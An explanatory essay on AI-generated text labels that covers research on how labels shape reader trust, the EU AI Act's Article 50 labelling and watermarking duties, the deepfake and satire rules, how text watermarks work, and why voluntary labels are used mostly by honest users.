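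The messages relied on evidence and expert opinion, which a reader can assess without knowing the author. Gallegos and colleagues expect a larger penalty for machine-written messages that sound personal. That fits Zhu and Molnar's experiment, in which people thought far worse of Alex when they knew a chatbot had written the email. A label on the airport post might lower readers' opinion of the traveller without changing their opinion of the lesson.

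Even if AI labels don't weaken propaganda, they may help readers who prefer posts written by people decide what to skip.

### True content and posts without a label

An AI label does harm if it makes readers doubt things that are true. Gallegos and colleagues found no sign of this in how people judged their messages. However, they cite a 2023 paper by Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi, who found that people distrusted headlines labelled as AI-generated even when the headlines were true or a person had written them. Altay and Gilardi attributed this to people taking the label to mean that AI had done everything.

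If that explanation is right, the wording of a label matters a great deal. A journalist who asks a model to tighten a headline and one who publishes whatever the model produces might both use "AI-generated", and readers would assume that both had published unedited output. "Written by a person, edited with AI" would describe the first journalist's work more accurately, but a careless publisher could also use it to make machine-written text look more respectable.

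Readers may also draw conclusions from the absence of a label. When Gallegos and colleagues asked the group without a label who had written the message, 39% said a person, 31% said AI, and the rest were unsure. They were less inclined to assume a human author than Zhu and Molnar's participants, perhaps because the question itself suggested AI. Each had seen only one message, so they couldn't have learned to treat a missing label as a sign of anything.

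On a site where many posts carry labels, readers might start to take a missing label as a guarantee that a post is sincere or written by a person. Quartz describes a study in which fact-check warnings on some false stories made unmarked false stories seem more legitimate, an "implied truth" effect. The effect disappeared when reliable sources carried a "verified" label. A comparable label for human writing would be much harder to award, because someone would first have to establish that a person wrote the text.

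### What European law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required some AI labels since 2 August 2026. Lawmakers postponed other parts of the Act that summer, but Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) confirms that these transparency duties took effect on time. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to Faegre Drinker (2026).

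The EU's AI Act gives separate duties to providers, the companies that supply AI systems, and to deployers, who use them professionally. Providers must put a machine-readable mark in what their systems generate, including text. Readers need software to detect this mark. Systems that were on the market before August have until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026).

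Under guidelines that the European Commission (2026) published in July, AI-generated summaries need a mark, as does AI rewriting that changes a text's style, structure and meaning. Spelling corrections, light polishing and translations don't. If the stranded traveller had a chatbot write her whole post, it would need a mark, and it probably would too if the chatbot made her own draft punchier. If she wrote the post in Portuguese and had a model translate it, it wouldn't need one.

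Deployers have to add a visible label, but this duty covers machine-written or AI-altered text only if it is published to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as politics, public health or consumer safety. One of the Commission's examples is a weather service that uses a model to write storm warnings for social media.

Even then, the deployer can leave the label off if a person has reviewed the text and a named person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it. The reviewer must know the subject and examine the substance, including, at a minimum, checking the facts. A quick spelling check or a review by another AI system isn't enough.

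Most machine-written posts therefore need no visible label. The traveller isn't using the chatbot professionally, and her night on the airport floor is unlikely to count as a matter of public interest. A research team that repeated the r/changemyview experiment in the EU today would probably have to label its political comments, because checking them for harmful content is not the same as checking whether they are true.

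A separate rule covers deepfakes and applies only to images, audio and video. A deepfake resembles people, objects, places or events that exist or plausibly could, and would falsely seem authentic to somebody in its likely audience. A sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower doesn't count, since nobody should mistake it for a real event. The deployer must label a deepfake even if there was no intention to deceive.

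A lighter duty applies when a deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work. The deployer must still disclose that AI made or altered the material, but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The label only covers origin, so a satirist doesn't have to say that the work is a joke. California's notice required disclosure of both the material's origin and the fact that it was a joke.

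The Commission interprets "evidently" strictly. Irony, exaggeration and a setting known for satire all help a work qualify, but the ordinary labelling rule applies if the audience might be unsure what it is looking at. Satire that is hard to recognise therefore needs a plainer label. This protects the people most likely to be fooled, but it weakens deadpan parody, which is funny because it looks real.

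The lighter duty doesn't extend to written satire. A machine-written satirical article about politics might fall under the public-interest rule, because the Commission counts communicating opinions as informing the public. An editor could avoid the label by reviewing the article, but it is unclear what checking the facts would involve when the claims are deliberately absurd.

### Copied text and dishonest users

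Because a visible label is separate from the text it describes, anyone can paste a labelled post into another site without the label, or quote one sentence of a satirical article as if it were news. The Commission doesn't expect people who publish deepfakes to plan for what strangers do with them outside the likely audience, and it only encourages platforms to preserve machine-readable marks.

Some marks survive copying because they are in the wording itself. *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (Masnick, 2026) discusses the watermark that Anthropic has added to Claude's text and a similar one that Google uses in Gemini. A text watermark slightly changes a model's odds of picking each token (a word or part of a word). In one common design, a secret rule divides the possible next tokens in half, and the model picks more often from one half. A program that knows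 the rule can count how many of a text's tokens come from the favoured half.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a watermark's favoured words make up 60% of watermarked text and, by chance, half of ordinary writing. A watermarked 700-word article would have about 420 favoured words instead of 350, which is more than five standard deviations above chance. The 27-word airport post, if watermarked, would have about 16 instead of 13 or 14. Human posts that short would reach 16 by chance quite often, so the watermark would be nearly useless at that length. Thorough rewriting also weakens a watermark, and anyone running a downloaded model can avoid adding one.

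Masnick argues that the costs of the European rules will fall mostly on people who use AI properly. The same problem affects voluntary labels, because people with nothing to hide are more likely to use them. Suppose that half of 1,000 posts are machine-written, 400 by honest users and 100 by deceptive ones, and that half of the honest users label their posts but only 5% of the deceptive ones do:

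| | Labelled "AI" | No label |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0 | 500 |
| Machine-written, honest user | 200 | 200 |
| Machine-written, deceptive user | 5 | 95 |

A reader who skips every labelled post avoids 200 honest posts and only five deceptive ones. People wrote 63% of the unlabelled posts, compared with 50% of all posts, so a missing label is weak evidence of a human author. If every honest user added a label, that figure would rise to 84%. Readers would then have better reason to trust an unlabelled post, but they would also extend that trust to the same 95 deceptive posts.
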